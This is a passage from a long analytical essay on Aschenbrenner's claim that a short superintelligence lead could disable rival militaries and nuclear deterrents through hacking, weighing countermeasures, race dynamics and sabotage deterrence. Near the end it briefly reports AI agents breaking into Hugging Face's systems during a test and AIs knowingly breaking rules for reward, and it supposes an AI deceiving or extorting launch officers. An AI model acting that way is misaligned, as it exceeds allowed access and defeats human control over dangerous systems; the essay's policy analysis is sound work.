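A rival could protect its missile batteries and command posts with the same isolation and guards that Aschenbrenner recommends for AI laboratories. His line about hacking "any" military system covers only undefended ones, so it doesn't apply to a guarded, isolated network. It therefore wouldn't support a reply that superintelligence would defeat measures that stop people.

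An army is harder to isolate than a data center, which can do most of its work at one site, because it has to pass orders and radar tracks between thousands of moving units. Every antenna that receives a signal is a possible way in. Ships and aircraft also need software updates and spare parts from contractors, whose own networks may be easier to enter.

An air gap also protects less against sabotage than against theft, because a saboteur only has to get a small program in, while a thief who wants an AI model has to get a very large file out. Stuxnet could do its damage without further instructions from outside.

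The saboteur gives up some control in return, because nobody outside can correct the program if something unexpected happens. A superintelligence would probably need far more computing power than a radar or a missile launcher has, so it could not easily be sent along with the program to deal with surprises and would have to foresee them instead.

Shared software could make many systems fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. If the 100 air-defense batteries in the earlier example all ran the same software, they would no longer fail independently. An attack with a 95 percent chance of working on that software could have the same chance of disabling every battery, instead of less than 1 percent.

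Exploiting a flaw in widely shared software is the most plausible way for hacking to disable a large part of an army at once. It would work best on the commercial products that armed forces use for email, supplies and personnel records, and less well on weapons, which often run specialized software of different ages. An army that lost its supply records would soon have trouble moving fuel and ammunition, but its troops could still fire what they had. The attacker's own forces may also use the same product and be exposed to the same flaw, and one repair can protect every machine that receives it.

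### Preparation time and a lead of months

The Ukrainian operations took between two and 31 months to prepare, and Stuxnet took five years. RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence*, written shortly before the war with Iran, warned that American hacking operations there might need years of preparation and that some systems would stay out of reach. A state with a three-month lead would have to prepare and carry out an attack on a whole army before its rival caught up, and an army has far more targets than a few power companies.

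AI would shorten some parts of the work more than others. The hackers who cut the power in 2015 spent five months reaching the control systems and 14 months learning to use them. If AI had cut the learning to two weeks but gained access no faster, the operation would still have taken five and a half months. If AI had made both stages ten times faster, the total would have been just under two months. For the short-lead claim to hold, AI would have to speed up both stages by something like that much, across thousands of systems.

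Even a superintelligent attacker may have to wait for a contractor to visit an isolated base, for a scheduled update, or for a ship to return to port. It could try to create an opportunity sooner by bribing a technician or faking an urgent repair, but each attempt could alert the rival.

The attacker could, however, start with access it already had, because intelligence agencies enter foreign networks years before they need them. At the Senate hearing in April, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, accused adversaries of "pre-positioning disruptive capabilities" in American infrastructure and mentioned Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to China. A government could give its superintelligence the network access its spies had gained and the manuals they had stolen. Months might then be enough for targets that the spies had already reached.

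Such access can disappear at any time. A rival that saw an intelligence explosion beginning elsewhere would have good reason to search its networks, replace suspect equipment and practice fighting without those networks. It might also attack first. Situational Awareness predicts that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" in the early period, and a rival that expected to lose the use of its weapons within months would have a strong reason to use them sooner.

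## Whether hacking could stop nuclear retaliation

A country that lost its radars, radios and supply computers could still threaten to destroy its attacker's cities, as long as some of its nuclear weapons worked. China and the United States, the rivals Aschenbrenner has in mind, both have nuclear weapons. A short lead would be decisive between them only if the leading country could stop nuclear retaliation within a few months, by hacking or by other means.

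### What Aschenbrenner claims about nuclear deterrents

Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He makes this claim in the China chapter of Situational Awareness, in a short subsection titled "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors would find missile trucks and submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the rival's nuclear forces. After an industrial boom, robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

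All three methods need a great deal of hardware, so they support the long-lead claim. None of them is hacking. He comes closest to mentioning it when he remarks in parentheses that he has not even considered completely new paradigms, "e.g., remotely deactivating all the nukes". He describes no mechanism, understandably, since he offers this as an example of something nobody can foresee. He may mean hacking, but the phrase would also fit a device that ruined warheads from a distance.

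The short-lead claim comes soon afterwards, under the same heading. There Aschenbrenner says that hacking could shut down "militaries", but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A reader could easily infer that hacking would disarm a nuclear power, since a military that no longer functions presumably can't launch missiles. The essays don't state this conclusion, though Aschenbrenner came close to it when he told Patel about deactivating the enemy's arsenal.

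Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the same question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. Their article asks in its title whether AI will mean "the end of mutual assured destruction", and they explained their reasoning at length on a podcast by 80,000 Hours. They describe three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability:

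- destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike";
- disable its nuclear command and control, meaning the people, warning systems and communications through which leaders order nuclear forces to act;
- build missile defenses that could stop the retaliation.

The sensors and drones Aschenbrenner describes would mainly serve a "splendid first strike", which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, and the interceptors he describes are a form of missile defense. Hacking would mostly be used against nuclear command and control, which he barely discusses.

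### Why disabling almost every weapon may not be enough

A nuclear force that keeps 5 percent of its weapons can still destroy cities, whereas an attacker can defeat an army left with the same share of its air defenses. Suppose a state has 200 units that could retaliate, such as submarines, missile trucks and silos. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each unit, independently of the others, two would survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent.

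| Chance of disabling each unit | Units expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10 | Less than 0.01 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.02 | 98 percent |

To be 99 percent sure of disabling every unit, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000 per unit. Some units also matter far more than others. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

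A flaw shared by every unit would make retaliation much less likely, but much larger if it came. If all 200 units relied on the same software, and an attack on that software had a 99 percent chance of working, the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of facing no retaliation. The expected number of survivors would still be two, because all 200 units would survive in the other 1 percent of cases.

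Variety among the units reduces this danger. Suppose 190 of them share the flaw and the attacker has to defeat the other ten one by one. If each of these eleven attacks has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling every unit falls to 0.99^11, or about 90 percent. If those ten units can launch without relying on any computer the attacker can reach, hacking alone cannot prevent retaliation.

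Even an unreliable fallback makes retaliation much more likely. If the hack works on every unit but each crew has a 1 percent chance of launching by some manual method, the chance that nobody launches is again 13 percent. If each crew's chance is 5 percent, the chance that nobody launches falls to about 1 in 28,500.

These percentages are invented, and a real attacker would have to guess them. If its advisers thought the chance of disabling each unit was equally likely to be 99 or 99.9 percent, the overall chance of success would be about 48 percent, which is a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

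### What a leader could gain without disarming its rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the nuclear balance in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. One of its examples of subnuclear dominance is a cyberweapon against a state's infrastructure. Even a hack that blacked out a rival's cities and crippled much of its army would be subnuclear dominance. Aschenbrenner defines a decisive military advantage as the ability to destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties, so it requires a strategic monopoly.

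The political scientist James Fearon explains why the difference matters in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion.

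Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that has lost on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it may be willing to outbid the winner if its survival is at stake. Winter-Levy similarly argues that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues the Russians care about most, even though the American economy is about 15 times larger.

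Subnuclear dominance could still be very useful when less is at stake. Fearon thinks an AI that rooted out every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's own communications and sensors "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether an attacker could do it without alerting the victim. If it is realistic, the leading state might win a war over disputed territory that its rival did not consider worth a nuclear exchange. That would be a major gain from a short lead, though much less than the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes.

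### Countermeasures for a state that is behind in AI

Fearon, whose use of "AGI" includes superintelligence, argues that even a state without AGI could keep its deterrent. He imagines how a defender might respond if AI learned to break into nuclear command and control. The defender could isolate those systems much more strictly than it does now. Some orders have to travel by radio, but the sender and receiver could protect them by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Crews could also program a missile's target on isolated equipment before launch, leaving no later signal for an attacker to hijack, though Fearon admits that this would be dangerous.

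He expects the effects of hacking to be temporary in any case. Technicians can restore a communications network and repair or replace sabotaged weapons, although the weapons could take a long time. An attacker who disabled the network would therefore have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

The defender could also stop relying on missiles. Fearon suggests that a frightened nuclear state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, much as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out. It could hide other bombs on the seabed or in distant orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. One colleague suggested to Fearon that if sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans,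 the great powers could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Some of these measures would work however intelligent the attacker was. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide where each missile truck parks tonight, no AI can predict the choice, because it has no information about the toss. AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

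Fearon is less convincing on hacking than on submarines and smuggled bombs. He writes that he "would be surprised" if nobody could make the radio links impenetrable, but that is only a reasonable hunch. Stuxnet also showed that an air gap can fail, and even a stricter one would have to let in people and spare parts. His better argument is that an attack on a nuclear force could not be fully tested. It would depend on thousands of steps that nobody has carried out together, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

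### Attacking nuclear command and control

Winter-Levy is more worried about hacking than Fearon is. He considers it the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, sensors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centers. He thinks such networks almost certainly have flaws, some of which might let one state break into another's network.

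He sees three obstacles. Nuclear states protect these networks better than almost any others, with backups that run different software on different frequencies. An attacker would probably need to stay inside for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its code on the real network, so it would have to practice on a copy, and secrecy would limit the copy's accuracy.

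The first two obstacles would probably shrink if the attacker's AI were far better than the defender's. A superintelligence might find flaws in several kinds of software at once and hide more effectively. It would help less with the third, because reasoning alone can't reveal a setting that the defender has never written down or transmitted. Defenders are also using AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding it to the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, although nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority than planning and intelligence work.

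Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. Lalwani describes the "letter of last resort" that British missile submarines carry. Hackers could not alter this sealed letter, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain the prime minister's instructions to fire back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected that an attack had destroyed the leadership. According to War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version.

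The letter is probably safer from hacking than a dead hand. A dead hand depends on sensors and communications, so an intruder might be able to blind it or set it off by accident. But the letter has a weakness too, because it is written for a case in which the country has been destroyed. If a hack silenced every transmitter in Britain without an explosion, the submarine commander might wait for days while trying to find out what had happened. An attacker could hope to use those days, but would also risk the commander wrongly concluding that Britain had been destroyed and firing.

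A government could also give more officers the authority to launch without an order from the capital. An attacker who cut off the leaders would then achieve very little. But Winter-Levy warns that delegation makes an accidental launch more likely, as does sending fewer signals or driving missile trucks faster. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), the Bulgarian news site Fakti's summary of his and Lalwani's analysis, adds that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems may require fewer steps before a counterattack. So fear of such hacking could make nuclear war more likely even if the hacking would never work.

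### Whether a delay would be enough

An attacker might need a hack only to delay retaliation. Winter-Levy suggests that the delay could give the attacker time to find and destroy the weapons by other means. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If the defender's leaders could not give orders for an hour, the attacker might destroy many of their missiles before they could order a launch.

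Govind Pimpale's work makes it more plausible that hacking could stop nuclear retaliation. His paper *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning wouldn't have to search the forests for them. A hack that kept warning systems from raising an alarm and delayed the order to disperse could leave the launchers in their garrisons until the attacker's missiles arrived.

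This plan wouldn't work against submarines already at sea, because their crews can still fire after an hour or even a week of silence. It also requires the leader to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons, by Winter-Levy's estimate. Hacking would then be the first step in a nuclear attack, rather than a way to win through computer networks before anyone has built new weapons.

Missile defenses could stop some of the missiles fired by units that survive the attack. In the example of 200 units, suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, each survivor fires one missile, and defenses stop 90 percent of those. The defenses would raise the chance that no missile gets through from 13 to 82 percent. But a submarine that fired 200 warheads would still get about 20 through. Pimpale says that the United States has only 44 interceptors with 55 percent accuracy,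 enough to stop about 24 warheads if each interceptor is aimed at a different one. He thinks AI could cut costs enough to make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space affordable. Even if he is right, a state with a lead of a few months would have to fight with roughly the defenses it already had.

### How much risk a leader might accept

A leader might also decide that a few nuclear explosions were acceptable. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about this among nuclear strategists. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

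On the damage-limitation view, the attacker in the example might be willing to act with a 99 percent chance of success against each unit. It should then expect two units to survive, with about a 5 percent chance that five or more do. But if one of the survivors is a submarine, two units could carry hundreds of warheads. An attacker that accepts the loss of even two cities also fails to meet Aschenbrenner's definition, which requires winning without significant casualties.

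Political leaders have also been reluctant to use such advantages. For several years after 1945, the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not, yet the United States never attacked it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to fear of another war and to a belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the AI, and then risk the country's survival on its being right. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

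### Whether the defender would have time

Several of the countermeasures take years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only give a state time to strengthen its deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI couldn't do this fast enough. If the lead lasts many years, this is a serious objection to Fearon. He lists many possible countermeasures, but the leading state could keep inventing responses to them while the defender was still building the first one.

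If the lead lasts only months, the leader is short of time too. The defender's quickest measures need little technology. If it has prepared, it can send launchers out of their garrisons, hand out printed codes or delegate launch authority within days or weeks. Lalwani also mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles. Seabed bombs and new kinds of torpedoes would take far longer, but the leader would also need more than a few months to fill the oceans with sensors.

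However, the defender has to know that it is in danger. Satellite images can reveal that the leading state is building thousands of interceptors, but not that its AI is getting better at breaking into networks or analyzing intelligence the government already has. Winter-Levy worries that a rival may not respond to a breakthrough it hasn't noticed, and he expects dangerous "windows of vulnerability" whenever AI advances faster than states adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realized, partly because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can neglect its own deterrent for years.

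### The limits of human foresight

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's case for countermeasures but doubt that people can settle whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that speculating about it may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defenses and disable command and control.

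These are good reasons not to call the feat impossible, but they give no reason to think it likely, let alone that it would be ready within three months. Fearon objects that nobody can sensibly discuss policy if people may assume AI has any power the laws of physics allow, because every defense then fails by assumption.

His defense has one gap. If an AI could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons, he says, "Okay, not sure what could be done in that case." Aschenbrenner similarly spoke to Patel of tricking the opposing generals. If only one person can order a launch, an AI could stop the whole force from launching by frightening or deceiving that person. Delegating launch authority would protect against this too, because the AI would have to win over a separate officer for each submarine and launcher, including some it had no way to contact.

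## What later writers concluded from the claim

Most writers who took up Aschenbrenner's military claim focused less on whether it was true than on what states would do if they believed it, because a government that fears being disarmed by superintelligence may act without knowing whether the fear is justified. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must win the race to superintelligence, while others who started from the same premise concluded that no one should race to build it.

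### Why a rival might strike first

Aschenbrenner models the deal he would offer China on the bargain over nuclear technology. Under that bargain, other countries accepted limits on nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses, and American military power backed the rules. He would make the offer only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", because by then China would know it had lost and would have to negotiate.

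Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous "limited window" before the leader has pulled away for good, when every state that is behind will want to disable the leader's data centers. He adds that AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan are both forecast for about 2027. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and he compares this to a hypothetical 1960 in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin.

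States have considered preventive attacks of this kind before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack happened, but neither the Soviet Union nor China threatened to make its rivals defenseless within months.

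A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the rival believes. Let *p* be the chance, in the rival's opinion, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Let *s* be the chance that an attack on the data centers stops the project, and *q* the chance that the attack starts a war as bad as being disarmed. If a failed attack leaves the rival facing the same danger as before, attacking is the better choice when

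*q* < *sp* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*p*).

If the attack has an 80 percent chance of working, a rival that puts *p* at 50 percent should attack when the risk of war is below about 44 percent, while one that puts *p* at 5 percent should attack only when the risk is below about 4 percent. The numbers are invented, and real governments don't decide this way, but the formula uses the rival's estimate of the leader's abilities, not the leader's true abilities.

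The hacking claim makes this worse because a rival would have to decide earlier. Satellites would show robot factories being built but not an AI learning to hack, so a rival that feared hacking would have to decide while the AI was still in training, with very little evidence of what it could do.

Aschenbrenner's deal fits badly with these incentives. A rival's last chance to prevent an American victory comes just as that victory becomes clear. If the United States were about to gain "complete dominance", China would have only an American promise not to interfere. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, but he does not explain why China would trust it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would be useful here if someone worked out how to do it in time.

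### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and accept it for the sake of argument. They conclude that a state racing to superintelligence would risk war with its rivals. If it got past that risk, it might lose control of the AI, and if it kept control, it would probably lose its democracy.

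Some later writers think superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if military ability jumped suddenly and nuclear deterrence stopped working. If ability grew gradually, rivals could build their own AI to keep up, or see defeat coming and interfere. This makes the claim that a short lead would be decisive more important than its brief treatment in the series suggests. If a lead took two or three years to turn into weapons, opponents could use that time to attack or to steal the technology. The case for a race therefore depends on a sudden advantage, and hacking is the most sudden one Aschenbrenner lists.

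Katzke and Futerman discuss cyberattacks mainly as something China or Russia might use against an American AI project, alongside conventional weapons and even small nuclear ones, and do not mention hacking when they describe the advantage superintelligence would bring. They accept that a full nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as letting the project finish. But the attacker might judge that a limited strike would stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. A conventional or cyber attack would not break China's official promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly got into direct military conflict. The game shows what its players found plausible, which may differ from what governments would do.

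A racing state could avoid this danger if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence means, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think the electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers would reveal it. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either state to spend time on safety, and a lead was supposed to provide that time.

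Better security does not solve the problem either. A rival that steals the work erases the lead, but one that can't steal it has only force left. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories would therefore make a successful theft less likely and an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work for security makes it easier to destroy in one strike.

Rendall and colleagues take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence, but argue that loss of control would be both more likely and more harmful if the claim were true. An AI able to defeat any army could do more damage, and the sudden jump in ability that produced it would leave less time to test whether it obeys. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of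 the incident as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A state that used an AI to attack an enemy's military networks would need it to obey limits, such as disabling the radars but leaving the nuclear warning system alone.

The same abilities also threaten democracy. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligences could hack domestic military and election systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controls such an AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country would have over its enemies. A race to build superintelligence would also require speed and secrecy, which would leave voters and courts little chance to limit that power.

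### Whether restraint could hold

Aschenbrenner thinks restraint would collapse because each side would gain so much by cheating. Katzke and Futerman disagree, and their disagreement comes down to what a state gains by racing alone. They describe a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives these values to the four outcomes:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
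|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's table prints the 2 and the 0 in the reverse of the usual order, but its explanation only makes sense if the 2 goes to a state that races alone and the 0 to a state that holds back alone.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or *t* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these values, inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

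The result depends on valuing a lone victory at 2. Someone who thinks the winner would keep control of its AI and gain lasting security might value it at 12. Racing is then worth 11*t* + 1, which is always more than the 10*t* from restraint, however much a state trusts its rival. Aschenbrenner's position is close to this, since he thinks a healthy American lead would probably be the safest outcome. Katzke and Futerman can defend their low number only by showing that war, loss of control or tyranny would probably spoil the victory. They make a good case that all three are serious dangers, but the number is a judgment, and an official who was confident in American engineers would choose a higher one.

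They illustrate the pressure to race with another example, in which the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, even though both countries would be safer if neither did. The United States would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 percent.

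Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce limits on superintelligence projects, because these would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They would not limit AI in general, because inspectors could not separate its many civilian uses from its military ones. They concede in a footnote that their plan would be much harder if developers could spread training over many sites or found much better algorithms. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would produce such algorithms. After five orders of magnitude of progress, a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take one. Inspectors would therefore have to act before the explosion started, while training still required a data center visible to satellites.

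### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They share Aschenbrenner's low opinion of treaties that nobody enforces. But they reject the "Manhattan Project" for AI that an advisory commission to Congress had proposed, a version of his government project. They imagine it as a desert compound that satellites could easily watch, staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. They argue that China would act before the project succeeded.

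"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. No great power would dare to seek a monopoly, because its rivals could wreck its AI projects. The paper describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, for which a zero-day in the iPhone or Slack might be enough. Next come hidden sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hidden sabotage could be hard to recognize, because developers can't fully predict how a training run will turn out and may blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

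This reverses the hacking claim, since the state that is behind hacks the leader's AI. That is a much smaller task than disabling an army, because the saboteur needs to reach only the few sites where the leader trains its best models. The shorter the lead, the less time those sites need to stay out of action.

A threat to hack makes a poor deterrent because a state can't demonstrate the weapon without making it less useful. A state can parade a missile and still fire it later, but showing a rival how to get into its data center tells the rival what to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. Governments could announce that they were willing to sabotage a rival, but if the state leading in AI had just locked down its laboratories, it might doubt that they could. The threat may also stop working when it matters most, since a more capable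 AI could better defend its own data center.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leader could protect its data centers. They argue that nobody can currently defend a building above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still get at the data center, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of digging or threaten other targets until the work stopped.

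The reply relies partly on the delay, so it is convincing for a state that starts digging late in the race but less so for one that starts early. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centers. They compare these to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Nobody would need such a promise if fortification were as hopeless as they suggest, although they argue that mere rumors of it could cause alarm.

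Deciding when to attack is also difficult. A nuclear power can see missiles leaving their silos, but no comparable signal shows that an AI project has gone from acceptable to intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues count setting such thresholds among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, meaning those that no technical fix will settle. They suggest that AIs could inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival was building something dangerous, but they admit this is speculative.

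Other analysts doubted that the standoff would work. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published a reply titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. That month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a list of changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looked harmless.

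Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND, who had helped write a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, later proposed almost the reverse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the race on the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They want to discourage attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient, because a rival gains little by striking data centers if the work soon continues elsewhere. The "rideout" in the title refers to nuclear strategy, where to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond.

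Resilience would calm a rival whose fears were moderate, but it might alarm one convinced that it was about to lose its armed forces, because a limited strike would no longer be an option and only surrender or something worse would remain. Resilience would also help the state that is behind by letting it keep using its own AI to repair its military software while under attack. A lead of a few months would probably be worth less if both sides were resilient than if both were fragile.

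### Doubts about the advantage and about preventive war

Some critics objected to an earlier step in Aschenbrenner's argument, the case for imminent AGI. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in Lawfare that it relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If he is right, governments have more time, but the military claim is unaffected, because it concerns what would happen once superintelligence existed, whether in 2028 or 2040. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the series with the evidence available by May 2026, beginning with the forecasts of computing power. The hacking claim cannot be scored in the same way because, unlike those forecasts, it has no dates or quantities attached.

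Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum disputed the value of winning the race in a 2025 paper, *Against racing to AGI*. Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, cite it for the point that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Stealing a finished model could end a lead overnight, but it would not help a state whose armed forces had already stopped working. The objection is therefore strongest if the leading state needs months to prepare its attack, as past operations suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warned that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave decision-makers less time to think in a crisis.

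In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues added that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. This makes Fearon's argument that countermeasures would protect a nuclear force less reassuring. Even if he is right that the weapons would survive, the officers in charge of them would also have to believe it.

AI makes it hard for states to correct mistaken beliefs about each other's military strength. Spies can't count an AI's abilities the way they count planes and missiles, and even its developers measure those abilities badly. Hacking adds to the problem because a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy is already inside its networks, so both sides could expect to win. States usually avoid war when the weaker side recognizes its weakness and makes concessions, but that doesn't work here because the attacker can't warn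 its victim without revealing its access.

Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Because superintelligence remains theoretical, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency is bad for safety, but it makes war less likely. It might end if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid falling permanently behind.

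Rendall and colleagues also report that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected China to join the race in earnest once its leaders understood the stakes, and his prediction may still come true. But if China is not racing, an American rush to build superintelligence could create the rival that is supposed to justify it. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

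### How the wording changed

Aschenbrenner began to drop the hedges around the hacking claim within the series itself. In the chapter on China, he calls it only "plausible" that a lead of months could be decisive, and only if the intelligence explosion is rapid. A few pages later, at the start of the chapter on a government project, he calls such a lead "potentially decisive in military conflict" without that condition. Later in that chapter, he imagines frightening demonstrations of AI, such as one "autonomously hacking critical systems", after which it will become clear that the technology is "utterly decisive".

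Many people who repeated Aschenbrenner's military argument left out the hacking. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an early digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the advantage to faster progress in all of science and technology, which is the long-lead claim. It says without hedging that superintelligence "will confer" the advantage. Katzke and Futerman likewise quote only his general statements about dominance. This reading is reasonable because the manuscript says so little about hacking, but it leaves out the main support for the short-lead claim.

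*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which classifies opinions about AI, changes the claim's wording the most. It describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to overpower everyone else. Its list of the abilities these supporters expect includes cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities". The paper credits the list as a whole to Aschenbrenner and to a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd.

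Aschenbrenner never wrote that hacking would disable retaliation. The phrase more likely comes from RAND. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025, Mitre described an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy defenses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". He was applying the vocabulary of nuclear war to hacking. In his example the victim can no longer hack back, but he does not say that it loses its missiles. Amadori and colleagues replaced "cyberstrike" with "capabilities", which made the claim far broader, because a great power's most important retaliatory capability is its nuclear force.

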